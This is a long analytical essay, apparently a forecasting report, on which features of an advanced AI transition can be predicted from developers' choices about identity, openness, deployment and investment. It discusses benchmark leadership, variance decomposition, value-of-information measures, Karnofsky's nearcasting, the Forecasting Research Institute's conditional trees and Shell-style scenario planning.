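# Which features of an advanced AI transition can be predicted from developers' choices

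## What it means to predict an AI transition from developers' choices

An AI transition is the change from today's world to one in which AI systems do most economically important work, including research. Most forecasts of it are about when it will happen. One can also ask how fast it will go once it has begun, how many organisations will share the lead, how safe their systems will be, and who will get to use them first. Some features of the transition may follow from decisions by the organisations that build AI, so anyone who knew those decisions could predict those features. Others may turn out much the same whoever is in charge, and there are some that nobody can predict.

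Companies' heavy spending on computing in 2026 was foreseeable. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in the essay *Situational Awareness* that world investment in AI would double every year and reach about $500 billion in 2026. By February 2026 the plans of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet alone came to more than $630 billion (Fortune, 2026). By the end of October, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the four companies' guidance for the year at $720–740 billion, with over $515 billion already spent. These totals are rough because they include some spending on things other than AI and leave out private firms and companies outside the United States, as Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) points out. Still, Aschenbrenner got the scale right two years ahead, and his forecast was, if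 anything, too low.

Predicting months ahead which company would lead in a given month, however, would have been guesswork. The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on it for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took first place, for a median of about seven weeks each, and some of those changes fell within the margin of error. The leader also depends on the measure. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found OpenAI's new model first overall but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at programming. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had GPT-6 Astra sharing first place with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, and Google three points behind. In mid-November, Claude Fable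 5.2 came first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a rival index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), although the OpenAI model was ahead in robotics.

The difficulty of a prediction depends partly on how specific it is. OpenAI held the lead for 194 days from September 2024 with two successive models, so the leading company changed less often than the leading model. The leading country did not change. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four.

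### The transition and its features

An AI transition is defined by the work that AI does, whereas most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are based on what AI could do. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares three of these. OpenAI's requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, Google's requires AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft's refers to matching humans at all tasks. Fletcher and Khan regard these definitions as political instruments, because the wording influences what outsiders measure and what a company can postpone. They have a good example in the leaked documents that tied AGI, for the purposes of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, to $100 billion in profits. A forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030 could therefore be right under one company's definition and wrong under another's.

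Counting work removes some of this trouble, but somebody still has to decide which work is economically important. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested a test that an AI agent passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing it is an AI. Under his proposal, "transformative AI" has arrived once agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Counting work also makes the transition depend on adoption as well as capability. A company could have a system able to do most jobs, but the transition would not happen until employers adopted it.

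A feature is anything about the course of the transition that one could forecast. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) lists eighteen candidates, from faster medical research and mass unemployment to centralised control of armies and takeover by AI systems with goals of their own. It mainly argues that the order of these changes is also a feature, and perhaps the most important one for planning. On one path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it speed up AI research itself, and the most advanced systems arrive in a world much like the present one. On another, AI agents spread through the economy first. Many people lose their jobs, a few become extremely rich, and society learns by trial and error to handle agents of roughly human ability before anything stronger appears. On a third, AI first changes how people find information and make decisions, leaving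 them either much better informed or badly misled when the later stages arrive.

Forethought thinks developers and funders might be able to change the order by funding some technologies ahead of others. It also thinks earlier changes are easier to predict than later ones. That is one reason for nearcasting, which means answering strategic questions as if advanced AI arrived in a world much like today's. Which of the eighteen are worth forecasting depends on the value of information, meaning how much an answer would change some other forecast or decision.

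### How frontier models get made, and by whom

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest current capability. It first uses many thousands of specialised chips to train a large neural network to predict what comes next in text and other data. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Progress on the Epoch index sped up by about 90% in April 2024, and Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the turn to reinforcement learning and to "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers can raise effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, by buying more chips or by using algorithms that get more out of each chip.

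The developer then chooses whether to use the finished model only inside the company (internal deployment), sell access to it, or publish its trained parameters, known as weights. Publishing the weights makes it an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Developers also commonly release models in stages. For example, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on September 30, 2026 and to the public two weeks later.

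In late 2026 the leading AI developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, topped the Epoch index in November. Meta is another American contender. The main Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, publish the weights of many of their models. The lead is the gap between the best developer and the next, measured in months or in capability. It can also be measured between groups of developers. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, though Mantell and Stewart put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

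A developer choice is a decision by an organisation that builds AI, or by its funders. Five kinds matter here. Identity is who builds AI, including whether they are companies or states, how many there are, and which countries they are in. Founders, investors and governments decide this between them, and no single developer does. Goals are what a developer is trying to achieve, which may differ from what it announces. Openness is how much it publishes, especially whether it publishes weights. Deployment is where it puts its systems to use and who gets them first, starting with its own researchers. Investment is how much it spends, on what, and with whose money.

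### Predicting a choice and predicting from a choice

Forecasts about developers often run two questions together. What will happen if a developer makes a certain choice? And which choice will the developer make? An answer to the first is a conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that some other event happens. A plain forecast needs both answers. If F is the feature and c stands for each possible choice in turn, then

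P(F) = Σ P(F | c) × P(c),

that is, the probability of the feature under each choice, weighted by the probability of that choice and added up.

The consequences of a choice can be easy to predict even when the choice itself is not. A company that has published its model's weights cannot take them back, because other people have copies. That conditional forecast is nearly certain, but it doesn't help predict whether the company will publish. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes an example. A fictional American company with a tradition of open release builds a model that is good at finding software flaws. After a fierce internal dispute, it publishes the weights with guardrails against misuse. Outsiders break the guardrails within months, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The story is fiction and not evidence,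 but in it the dispute could have gone either way, while most of what happens after publication was predictable from the decision to publish.

Spending, by contrast, is easy to predict, at least a few months out, because companies announce their budgets. In January 2026 the four big spenders' plans for the year came to more than $640 billion, and October's guidance was only about 14% higher. The implications for the ranking of models are much less clear, since Anthropic and OpenAI are not among the four and rent computing from other firms.

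The distinction also helps explain why a forecast failed. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a check of Aschenbrenner's forecasts by Anthropic's model Claude, done at a reader's request, found that his essay had missed the success of open models. Aschenbrenner could have been wrong about whether capable developers would keep publishing their models or about whether published models could keep up, and marking the forecast wrong does not distinguish between these mistakes.

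### How much a choice explains

Features of the transition fall into three groups. A robust feature comes out nearly the same whichever choices developers make; heavy spending on computing looks like one. A choice-dependent feature differs predictably from one choice to another. An example is how long rivals take to get an equally good model, which is close to zero if the developer gives its model away. An unpredictable detail, such as the name of the leading model next March, stays widely uncertain even when the choices are known. A robust feature must be predictable as well as largely independent of developers' choices. The date of a lucky scientific discovery might not depend on any company's policy but still be very uncertain, which would make it an unpredictable detail.

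For a feature that one can express as a number, the law of total variance makes the sorting exact. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, a standard measure of spread. If F is the feature and C the choice, then

Var(F) = E[Var(F | C)] + Var(E[F | C]).

Var(F) is the forecaster's total uncertainty about the feature. E[Var(F | C)] is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after learning the choice. Var(E[F | C]) measures how much the feature's average varies between choices. Dividing Var(E[F | C]) by Var(F) gives the share of the uncertainty that the choice explains.

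In an invented example, a developer has a new model, and F is the number of months before rivals catch up. The developer is equally likely to publish the weights, sell access or keep the model in-house, and the mean delays under these policies are 0, 6 and 12 months respectively. (A negative delay means that a rival had a comparable model first.) These means differ from the overall mean of 6 by 6, 0 and 6 months, so the variance between policies is (36 + 0 + 36)/3 = 24. Suppose the variance within each policy is 12, because rivals are sometimes quick and sometimes slow. The total variance is then 24 + 12 = 36, and the developer's choice explains 24/36, or two thirds, of it.

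Learning the policy reduces the forecaster's variance by two thirds, but it reduces the standard deviation by only about 40%, from 6 months to about 3.5.

A robust feature has a small total variance. A choice-dependent feature has a large total variance, and the choice explains a large share of it. An unpredictable detail also has a large total variance, but the choice explains little of it. There is no natural cut-off between large and small, and many features will fall in between. The CFG scenarios include an example of variance that no choice explains. A fictional company stakes everything on a training run with five times more computing than any public model has had. The company makes the same decision in both endings, but in one the gains are modest and AI shares collapse, while in the other the run succeeds and rivals rush to copy it.

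The explained share also depends on which choices the forecaster thinks possible, and how likely. In the example, the delays under each policy can stay exactly as they were while the share drops by almost two thirds:

| Policies the forecaster considers | Variance between policy means | Variance within policies | Share explained by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally likely | 24 | 12 | 67% |
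| Selling access or keeping in-house, equally likely | 9 | 12 | 43% |
| Selling access 90% likely, the other two 5% each | 3.6 | 12 | 23% |

In the bottom row, the choice explains little because the developer will almost certainly sell access, but publishing would still cut the expected delay from 6 months to nothing. A low share can therefore mean either that the choice makes no difference or that nearly everyone makes the same choice, and only the first would make it pointless to try to change the choice. Fletcher and Khan warn against treating the present course of AI as inevitable. The table gives one reason to take this warning seriously, since a forecaster who considers only the policies that companies follow now will conclude that policy hardly matters. Whether competition pushes every developer to the same choice is unsettled, and the question is a version of the old dispute over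 technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course regardless of who develops it.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) applies this kind of decomposition to test scores, though not to the transition itself. It divides the differences between language models' scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam of knowledge and reasoning, among computing power, release period, company, and whatever is peculiar to each model. Computing power was a strong predictor. Ten times more of it raised the log-odds of a good score by 0.79, enough to lift a model from 50% to about 69%. The company explained between 14% and 34% of the differences, depending on the sample of models. Algorithmic progress common to all developers had multiplied effective compute by 7.5, but it explained only 3–10% of the differences because every developer benefited from it. This shared progress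 explained more in samples where the models differed less in computing power, which is the same pattern as in the table.

The company figure is harder to interpret because it combines everything a company does differently, from its data to its staff. It therefore measures overall differences between companies, not the effect of any particular decision.

More generally, a choice can accompany an outcome without causing it. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, but publishing may not be the cause. Open models may trail because they are trained with less computation. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's open V4 Pro, from April 2026, took about 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Its speculative figure for Grok 4, a closed model that the American company xAI had released nine months earlier, is some fifty times larger. Companies that are already behind may also publish to win users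 they could not otherwise get. Publication can still help forecast the lag as long as the same sorts of company keep publishing. But making OpenAI publish its weights would not by itself set it back four months, so anyone who wants to change the outcome needs to know the cause.

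## How to decide which details are worth forecasting

A forecaster could ask thousands of questions about an AI transition, but most of the answers would be useless. Five tests help identify the details worth forecasting. Does the detail change an outcome that matters? Would knowing it change a decision? Would it stay the same if events went slightly differently? Can anyone check the forecast afterwards? Is there time to act on it?

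### The five tests

The size of the leading developer's lead matters because a company that is a year ahead has more time to work on safety, as the Centre for Future Generations points out, while one that is two weeks ahead has very little. The name of the winning model matters only if it is linked to something else, such as how careful the developer is.

A detail can matter a great deal without affecting what anyone does. The lecture *Value of Imperfect Information* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) gives an example in which carrying an umbrella costs $5, getting caught in the rain without one costs $50, and the chance of rain is 30%. Without a forecast, it is best to carry the umbrella every day, at $5 a day. With a perfect forecast, one carries it only on rainy days, at an average of $1.50 a day, so the forecast is worth $3.50 a day. If the umbrella cost nothing to carry, everyone would take it anyway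 and the forecast would be worthless, even though getting caught without one would still cost $50. A hospital deciding how much to spend on computer security could use a forecast of how good next year's open-weight models will be at hacking. But a government that would demand the same safety tests from any leading company does not need to forecast which company will lead in order to set those tests.

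Small changes in events, such as a delay to one order or building project, hardly affect total spending on computing because the total combines so many of them. But they can change which company ranks first in the model rankings on a particular day, since a company can miss first place by releasing a week late.

Some forecasting questions sound clear but are hard to settle. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of whether there will be "major progress" by 2030 in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. People could argue endlessly about what counts as major. The Centre for Future Generations asks a better question, which is whether the weights of any model that took more than 10^27 arithmetic operations to train are publicly available. However, making a question this precise can change what it measures. To settle whether AI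 with advanced planning abilities exists, McCaslin and colleagues ended up asking whether the researcher Joe Carlsmith would say he was at least 90% confident that it does. That is much easier to check, but the answer depends partly on Carlsmith's own judgement.

A forecast can also come too late to affect a decision. Before a company publishes a model's weights, a forecast that outsiders will break the guardrails within months might lead it to wait. After publication, the forecast is just as accurate but can no longer change the company's decision. It may still help other people, who have a few months to fix their software.

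The most important outcomes tend to do badly on the last two tests. If we wait until 2100 to learn whether AI has caused human extinction, it will be too late to act on the answer. McCaslin and colleagues therefore look for earlier events that help predict the distant one, much as the global temperature in 2040 would help predict how many people climate change will kill or displace by 2100. Another approach is to imagine that the distant event is about to happen.

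### Nearcasting

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced nearcasting, which is forecasting on the assumption that advanced AI will arrive in a world much like the present one. He was trying to decide what to fund, and many actions that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another. The assumption made it easier to choose between the theories, which was hard when the technology might be decades away.

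The nearcast is about a fictional company called Magma, which Karnofsky borrowed from an earlier analysis by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think that within about a year it can build AI able to automate scientific research. It trains its models by trial and error on many kinds of task, with people approving or disapproving of what they do, and nobody understands much of what goes on inside them. AI has many commercial uses but has not yet made economic growth explode. Magma can also hold a system back for 6 to 24 months for safety without worrying that a competitor will deploy a similar, less safe one in the meantime, perhaps because Magma is far ahead or because its closest competitors are about as cautious.

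The length of that delay matters because a company with a month to spare can't use a safety measure that takes a year. A delay of 6 to 24 months also looks generous now that the leader on the Epoch index changes so often, and it would probably have to come from cautious rivals rather than a large lead. The nearcast is best read as a conditional forecast of what a developer could do if it had that much time.

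Karnofsky compares choosing what to forecast to the difference between climate and weather. We can reasonably predict that the world will get warmer over the coming decades, but not whether it will rain on a given day a few weeks from now. He trusts predictions of what will be technically possible at a given price more than predictions of which products people will widely use or how they will live. He thinks it is often better to forecast that an extreme technology will exist, with clearly enormous consequences, than that a moderate one will beat its alternatives in the market. The spread of self-driving cars, for example, is harder to forecast than their technical feasibility because it also depends on regulation and economics. Employers' adoption of AI, on which an AI transition depends, is also harder to forecast than what AI will be able to do.

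He worries that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and notes that most of the best human knowledge came from observation and experiment, which a nearcast can't use. He expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects afterwards. The Magma story also implies a very sudden transition, since the decisive technology is a year away and the world has changed little. He thinks reality is most likely to differ from the story on this point. He still considers the exercise worthwhile, because nearcasts best fit the worlds in which AI arrives soon, and those worlds leave the least time to prepare. Repeating the exercise as the world changes would provide some feedback, though he wouldn't call it a good feedback loop.

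Pierre Wack, who ran scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, warned against this sort of assumption in *Scenarios* (1985). He wrote that forecasts usually assume tomorrow's world will be much like today's. They are right most of the time, which makes them dangerous, because they fail at the major shifts, when people need them most. Nearcasting partly avoids this problem because it assumes a major shift and holds only the surroundings fixed, but the surroundings change too. In Magma's world, human approval drives training. Since that nearcast was written in 2022, developers have come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning with tasks where a computer can check the result. Anyone using the nearcast today would have to ask which of its conclusions depended on human judgement.

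### Conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues, who work with the Forecasting Research Institute, found good questions in a different way, by asking people what would change their minds. Their conditional trees start from a distant outcome, in this case AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, and connect it to earlier events that would make it more or less likely.

Between May 2022 and October 2023 the team interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. In interviews of about an hour, participants first gave their probability of extinction. They then thought of events that might happen by some earlier date, were at least 10% likely, and would change that probability a lot. They described the best of these in more detail, gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened,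 and then did the same for later dates. The team promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

The interviews produced 75 resolvable questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and 13 of the questions later went into longer surveys that allowed about 20 minutes per question. The superforecasters also answered ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times as informative about extinction as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the 13 tree questions were more informative than all ten popular ones.

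Even the best questions would have left most of the uncertainty unresolved. The top question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, would have resolved an average of 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best of the popular questions.

Two of the tree questions are closely related to developers' choices. On average, the superforecasters thought extinction 2.5 times as likely if revenue from deep learning (the technique behind today's AI) passed a certain level by 2030. Their estimate barely changed if there was an AI arms race with a multipolar result, meaning several powers instead of one. The experts saw hardly any difference between the two questions, with ratios of 1.2 and 1.1, so it's unclear whether revenue is a better warning sign than the shape of the race.

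Only four to six experts answered any given question, so one person can decide the ranking. The highest-ranked question for 2030, on AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of things like voting or their own bank accounts, owed its score partly to one strongly positive opinion. For every question, at least one respondent would have learned little or nothing from the answer. The experts were also much more worried than the superforecasters, putting the probability of extinction at 16.8% on average compared with 0.25%, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of being worried.

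The comparison also favoured the trees, because the eight superforecasters who scored the questions had helped to screen those from the trees, partly for informativeness, while the questions from the forecasting sites were chosen mainly for popularity. The screening was also unreliable. As a check, the team kept a question picked at random from the bottom half of the list, on AI making purchases autonomously, and the experts then ranked it second among those for 2030. The ninefold advantage is decent evidence that popularity is a poor guide to informativeness, but weaker evidence that hour-long interviews with experts are the best alternative. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes a small contest at a 2023 forecasting conference in which people rated questions from a specially trained GPT-3.5 as more informative on average than questions written by others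 in the room, without knowing which were which.

All these scores also rely on people's predictions of how they would react. The questions for 2030 will be the first chance to check whether they change their minds as predicted.

### What an answer is worth

McCaslin and colleagues measure informativeness with a formula. If U is the outcome of interest and c is the event in the question, then

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c) ‖ P(U)),

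where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new probability q has moved from an old one p:

D(q ‖ p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

D is zero if the probability doesn't change, and it increases with the size of the change. The value of information (VOI) is therefore the average change that the possible answers would cause, weighted by how likely each answer is. With base-2 logarithms, the units are bits.

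Suppose the chance of a serious accident during an AI transition is 0.20. Indicator A is whether the leading developer releases its best model without outside testing, which has a 0.5 chance of happening. If the developer does this, the chance of an accident rises to 0.35, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 0.05. These two forecasts diverge from the original 0.20 by 0.088 and 0.136 bits, and the average, 0.112 bits, is the value of knowing A.

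Indicator B is the name of the leading company, which is equally likely to be X or Y. The chance of an accident is 0.21 if X leads and 0.19 if Y leads. Knowing B therefore provides about 0.0005 bits of information about whether an accident will happen, roughly 1/250 as much as knowing A.

These figures mean more next to the most that anyone could learn. That maximum is the entropy of U, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is to begin with:

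H(U) = −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U)).

A probability of 0.20 carries 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so A resolves about 15% of the uncertainty and B about 0.06%. McCaslin and colleagues rank questions by this percentage because a raw score in bits penalises people who are already nearly sure. Someone who puts extinction at one in a million can expect at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of learning something that would raise their estimate to 0.1%, so no question could score many bits for them.

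A dramatic event can be less worth forecasting than an ordinary one. For example, a warning sign might have a 1% chance of appearing but raise the probability of an accident from 0.20 to 0.90 if it did. Knowing whether it will appear is worth only 0.017 bits, less than a sixth of the value of A, because it almost certainly won't. The interviewees tended to propose events of this kind, and the question writers sometimes loosened the conditions to make them more likely.

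The formula is closely related to mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another on average. The two are identical if the forecaster's probabilities are consistent, that is, if

P(U) = P(c) × P(U | c) + P(not c) × P(U | not c).

The survey asked for P(U), P(c) and P(U | c), and this equation then gives P(U | not c), so the scores were mutual information. (A footnote in *Conditional Trees* goes further and equates the divergence for a single answer with the fall in entropy. That is wrong. In the example, learning that the developer will skip testing leaves the forecaster less certain than before, since 0.35 is closer to an even chance than 0.20 is, yet the divergence is positive. The two quantities agree only when averaged over both answers.)

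If a forecaster gives all four numbers, they may not fit together. Forecasting Research Institute's *voivod*, a software package for these calculations, has a separate function for that case. Molly's version of the calculation leaves inconsistent answers alone, on the grounds that if thinking about a question changed your mind about the outcome, the question was informative. In Molly's example someone first gives an outcome a probability of 10%, and then gives conditional probabilities that imply 13%. The score is then the mutual information plus the divergence between 13% and 10%, which is about 0.007 bits. A completely irrelevant question would get those 0.007 bits too, and that is some fifteen times the value of indicator B. For weak indicators, then, the score may mostly measure the benefit of thinking twice. (Molly's code also uses logarithms to base 10 while labelling the result as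 bits, so it would score A at 0.034. The rankings don't change.)

Indicator B was worth so little because X and Y would behave in nearly the same way. Suppose that the company's name affects the chance of an accident only through the decision about testing. An accident probability of 0.21 under X and 0.19 under Y then means that X would skip testing 53% of the time and Y 47%. If the companies differ more, the name becomes more valuable:

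| Chance that X skips testing | Chance that Y skips testing | Accident probability if X leads | Accident probability if Y leads | Value of knowing the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 47% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.0005 bits |
| 70% | 30% | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.016 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.069 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.112 bits |

In the bottom row, knowing who will lead is as useful as knowing the decision. It can never be more useful if the leader affects the outcome only through the decision, and it adds nothing for someone who already knows the decision. So whether forecasting who will lead is worthwhile depends on how differently the candidates would act and how well anyone can know that in advance.

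Bits measure changes in belief, whereas the umbrella example measured money saved by a better decision. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, connect the two by calling a measure of information valid if it matches the value of information to some decision-maker facing some decision problem. Kullback–Leibler divergence and entropy are valid, and so are squared distance and variance, which are behind the shares of explained uncertainty in the earlier example about rivals catching up. The plain distance between the old probabilities and the new ones is not. For A and B, the choice between the two valid pairs hardly matters, since by variance A explains 14% of the uncertainty and B again explains 0.06%. But a valid measure may not match the value of the information to the person asking. A company that would cancel a release if the accident probability went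 above 0.30, and otherwise go ahead, would gain nothing from learning the leader's name in the second row but would gain much from it in the third.

### What is settled, what is open and what depends on a choice

Before trying to predict anything, Wack's planners at Shell separated critical uncertainties from what he called predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences are still to come. For example, someone who knows the river and hears that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges can predict major effects at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that.

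In an early attempt in France, Shell's planners took two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market, and combined them into four scenarios that managers could not use. They made more progress by studying the interests of each oil-producing country. In all their scenarios, Iran's reserves would run down quickly relative to its production, so they concluded that Iran would stop trying to sell more oil and start trying to raise the price. This change had looked uncertain, but the planners could predict it from Iran's position. Shell's managers were ready for something like the 1973 oil crisis, although the planners had not predicted when it would come.

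A good way to find robust features is to write down several different futures and look for what happens in all of them. This method depends on getting the facts right, and Wack thought that poor observation caused more errors about the future than poor reasoning. He reproduced a 1978 forecast of world oil demand by a major company known for careful analysis. Actual demand in 1984 was far outside the forecast range.

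Money already spent on data centres is the best example in AI of a predetermined element, a future effect of something that has already happened. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which an American recession arrives in 2026 and companies still train record-breaking models, because the data centres were already funded and under construction. A predetermined element differs from a robust feature, which would hold whatever developers chose. Developers could have chosen not to build those data centres, but the money they have already spent fixes part of the next few years whatever they decide now.

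For that set of scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations began with 25 parameters that could change important decisions about policy, investment or research. It kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible, including whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether one developer is at least a year ahead, and whether powerful open-weight models exist. It left out job losses, though they are important, because they largely follow from how autonomous AI systems become. It also left out a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, because a blockade would affect the transition mainly by changing parameters already on the list.

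Nine yes-or-no parameters allow 2^9 = 512 combinations. The Centre discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten storylines, which became five scenarios with alternative endings. It left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse as irrelevant, because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because it thought those futures unlikely. That is a reasonable way to choose what to prepare for, but the scenarios are not evidence that publishing weights usually leads to disaster, since the Centre removed the cases where it doesn't.

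MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, ask how much of a state of affairs, good or bad, is due to a particular event. Let V be the total value of the state of affairs, T how long it lasts, and ΔV and ΔT the changes that the event makes to them. Then

significance = ΔV/ΔT, persistence = T, contingency = ΔT/T,

and multiplying the three together gives ΔV. Their example has four periods in which a state of affairs would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value. Without the event it would exist in the second and third periods only, and with the event it exists in all four. Persistence is 4. Contingency is 1/2, because the event accounts for half of the duration. Significance is 9/2, the average value of the two extra periods, and the product is 9, which is indeed 1 + 8.

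Contingency is the part that bears most directly on developers' choices. Suppose a company publishes a powerful model, a rival would have published an equally good one six months later, and the age of freely available models of this kind will last ten years. The company's decision accounts for half a year out of ten, so its contingency is 5%, however significant and long-lasting the consequences are. How often a rival would have got there depends on how common simultaneous invention is. MacAskill and colleagues say that their definitions make most intuitive sense when an event mainly makes something last longer. The definitions fit less well if publishing first also changes what comes afterwards, for example by giving outsiders six months to find the flaws while the model is still fairly weak.

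### Chaos

Some details remain unpredictable no matter how carefully anyone chooses the question. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they determine the outcome. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, calculated that uncertainty about the position of a pinball grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times (5^12), to a couple of centimetres, which is as large as the disks. Knowing the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

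More intelligence would not remove the limit on what can be forecast. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms and that chaos can amplify it surprisingly fast, so even an arbitrarily intelligent forecaster could not predict certain important things. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts this but denies that it would stop an AI from outsmarting humanity. No one can forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead, but some forecasters are still much better than others.

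Pinball is only an analogy for the AI transition, because nobody has measured anything like a factor of five per bounce for AI companies. But it illustrates how a feature can depend on a choice without being predictable from it. Nudging a pinball at the start changes where it will be after 12 bounces, but knowing about the nudge doesn't help anyone predict its position. Similarly, one researcher's decision to change employers might determine which company leads five years later, but a forecaster who knew about the move still couldn't tell which company that would be. In this report's terms, the leader would still be an unpredictable detail, although it could be highly contingent in MacAskill and colleagues' terms.

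We can still predict a lot about chaotic systems. The pinball, for example, will end up at the bottom of the table. A commenter on the forum version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggested asking a very intelligent machine for a plan that doesn't rely on predicting unpredictable things. People can do the same when they make their own plans. A funder who can't tell who will lead in 2029 can pay for safety research that any leader could use.

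### Do detailed scenarios mislead?

One argument against the stories about Magma and the Centre's scenarios is that every added detail is another chance to be wrong. Suppose a scenario specifies all nine of the Centre's parameters and has an 80% chance of being right about each, given that it was right about the ones before. Its chance of being right about all nine is 0.8^9, or about 13%. Yet details make a story more vivid and often more believable, so readers may think it more probable than the same story with fewer details. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

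The arithmetic is correct, so treating any one detailed scenario as the most likely future requires a very good reason. But writing out the details can show that a future is impossible. "One American company is far ahead" and "China is close behind America" both sound plausible, but they can't both be true under the Centre's definitions, because the first puts an American developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors and the second puts the best Chinese developer less than a year behind it. A forecaster who considered them separately could give each a 60% probability and never notice the contradiction. Shell's planners reached their conclusion about Iran in the same way, because they had to make production, reserves and national interests consistent with each other.

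Combining details can also make a question more informative. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the very best questions are conjunctions. For example, deaths caused by AI might lead governments to act, and a weak government response might mean only that nothing has gone wrong yet. Deaths followed by a weak response are worse news than either alone. A combination is less likely than its parts, but the value-of-information formula accounts for this by weighting each answer by its probability, so the score falls if the combination becomes too unlikely.

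Details also let readers grade a forecast afterwards. Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI investment is easy to check because it named a sum and a year. "Spending will be very high" would have been hard to get wrong, but nearly useless. It doesn't matter that the whole story is improbable, since readers can grade each claim separately, and a story that goes wrong at the end may still have been right about a great deal. But the author has to say which details are predictions and how confident they are. The Centre considered giving its scenarios probabilities but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously. Readers who want to know how likely the scenarios are therefore have to estimate the probabilities themselves, and a vivid story is a poor basis for those estimates.

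## Whether competition leads every developer to the same technology

If competition pushes every developer towards the same technology, a forecaster gains little from knowing who the developers are or what they want. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that competition does have this effect. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can delay the stream with barriers, but humanity will develop much the same technologies in much the same order whatever anyone decides. The paper predicts that these will include AI that replaces workers entirely, because AI that only assists workers can't compete with it. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. The paper also predicts that any country that refused such machines would soon fall far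 behind the rest.

The three of them founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. People who are building a technology have a motive for thinking that somebody else would build it anyway. Drago, one of their critics, compares their view in *Technocalvinism* to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Drago's company, Workshop Labs, has a commercial interest too, because it is developing AI that would work for individual people and help them stay in the economy.

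In this dispute, people mix up four claims about a new capability: that it will exist eventually, that it will arrive by a certain date, that it will arrive before or after the safeguards it needs, and that particular people will control it. The first can be true without the others. Barnett and colleagues accept that people may manage to delay a technology or regulate its use, and deny only that they can permanently give up a very useful one. Even if that is right, when the capability arrives, whether its safeguards come first, and who controls it could still depend on what developers choose.

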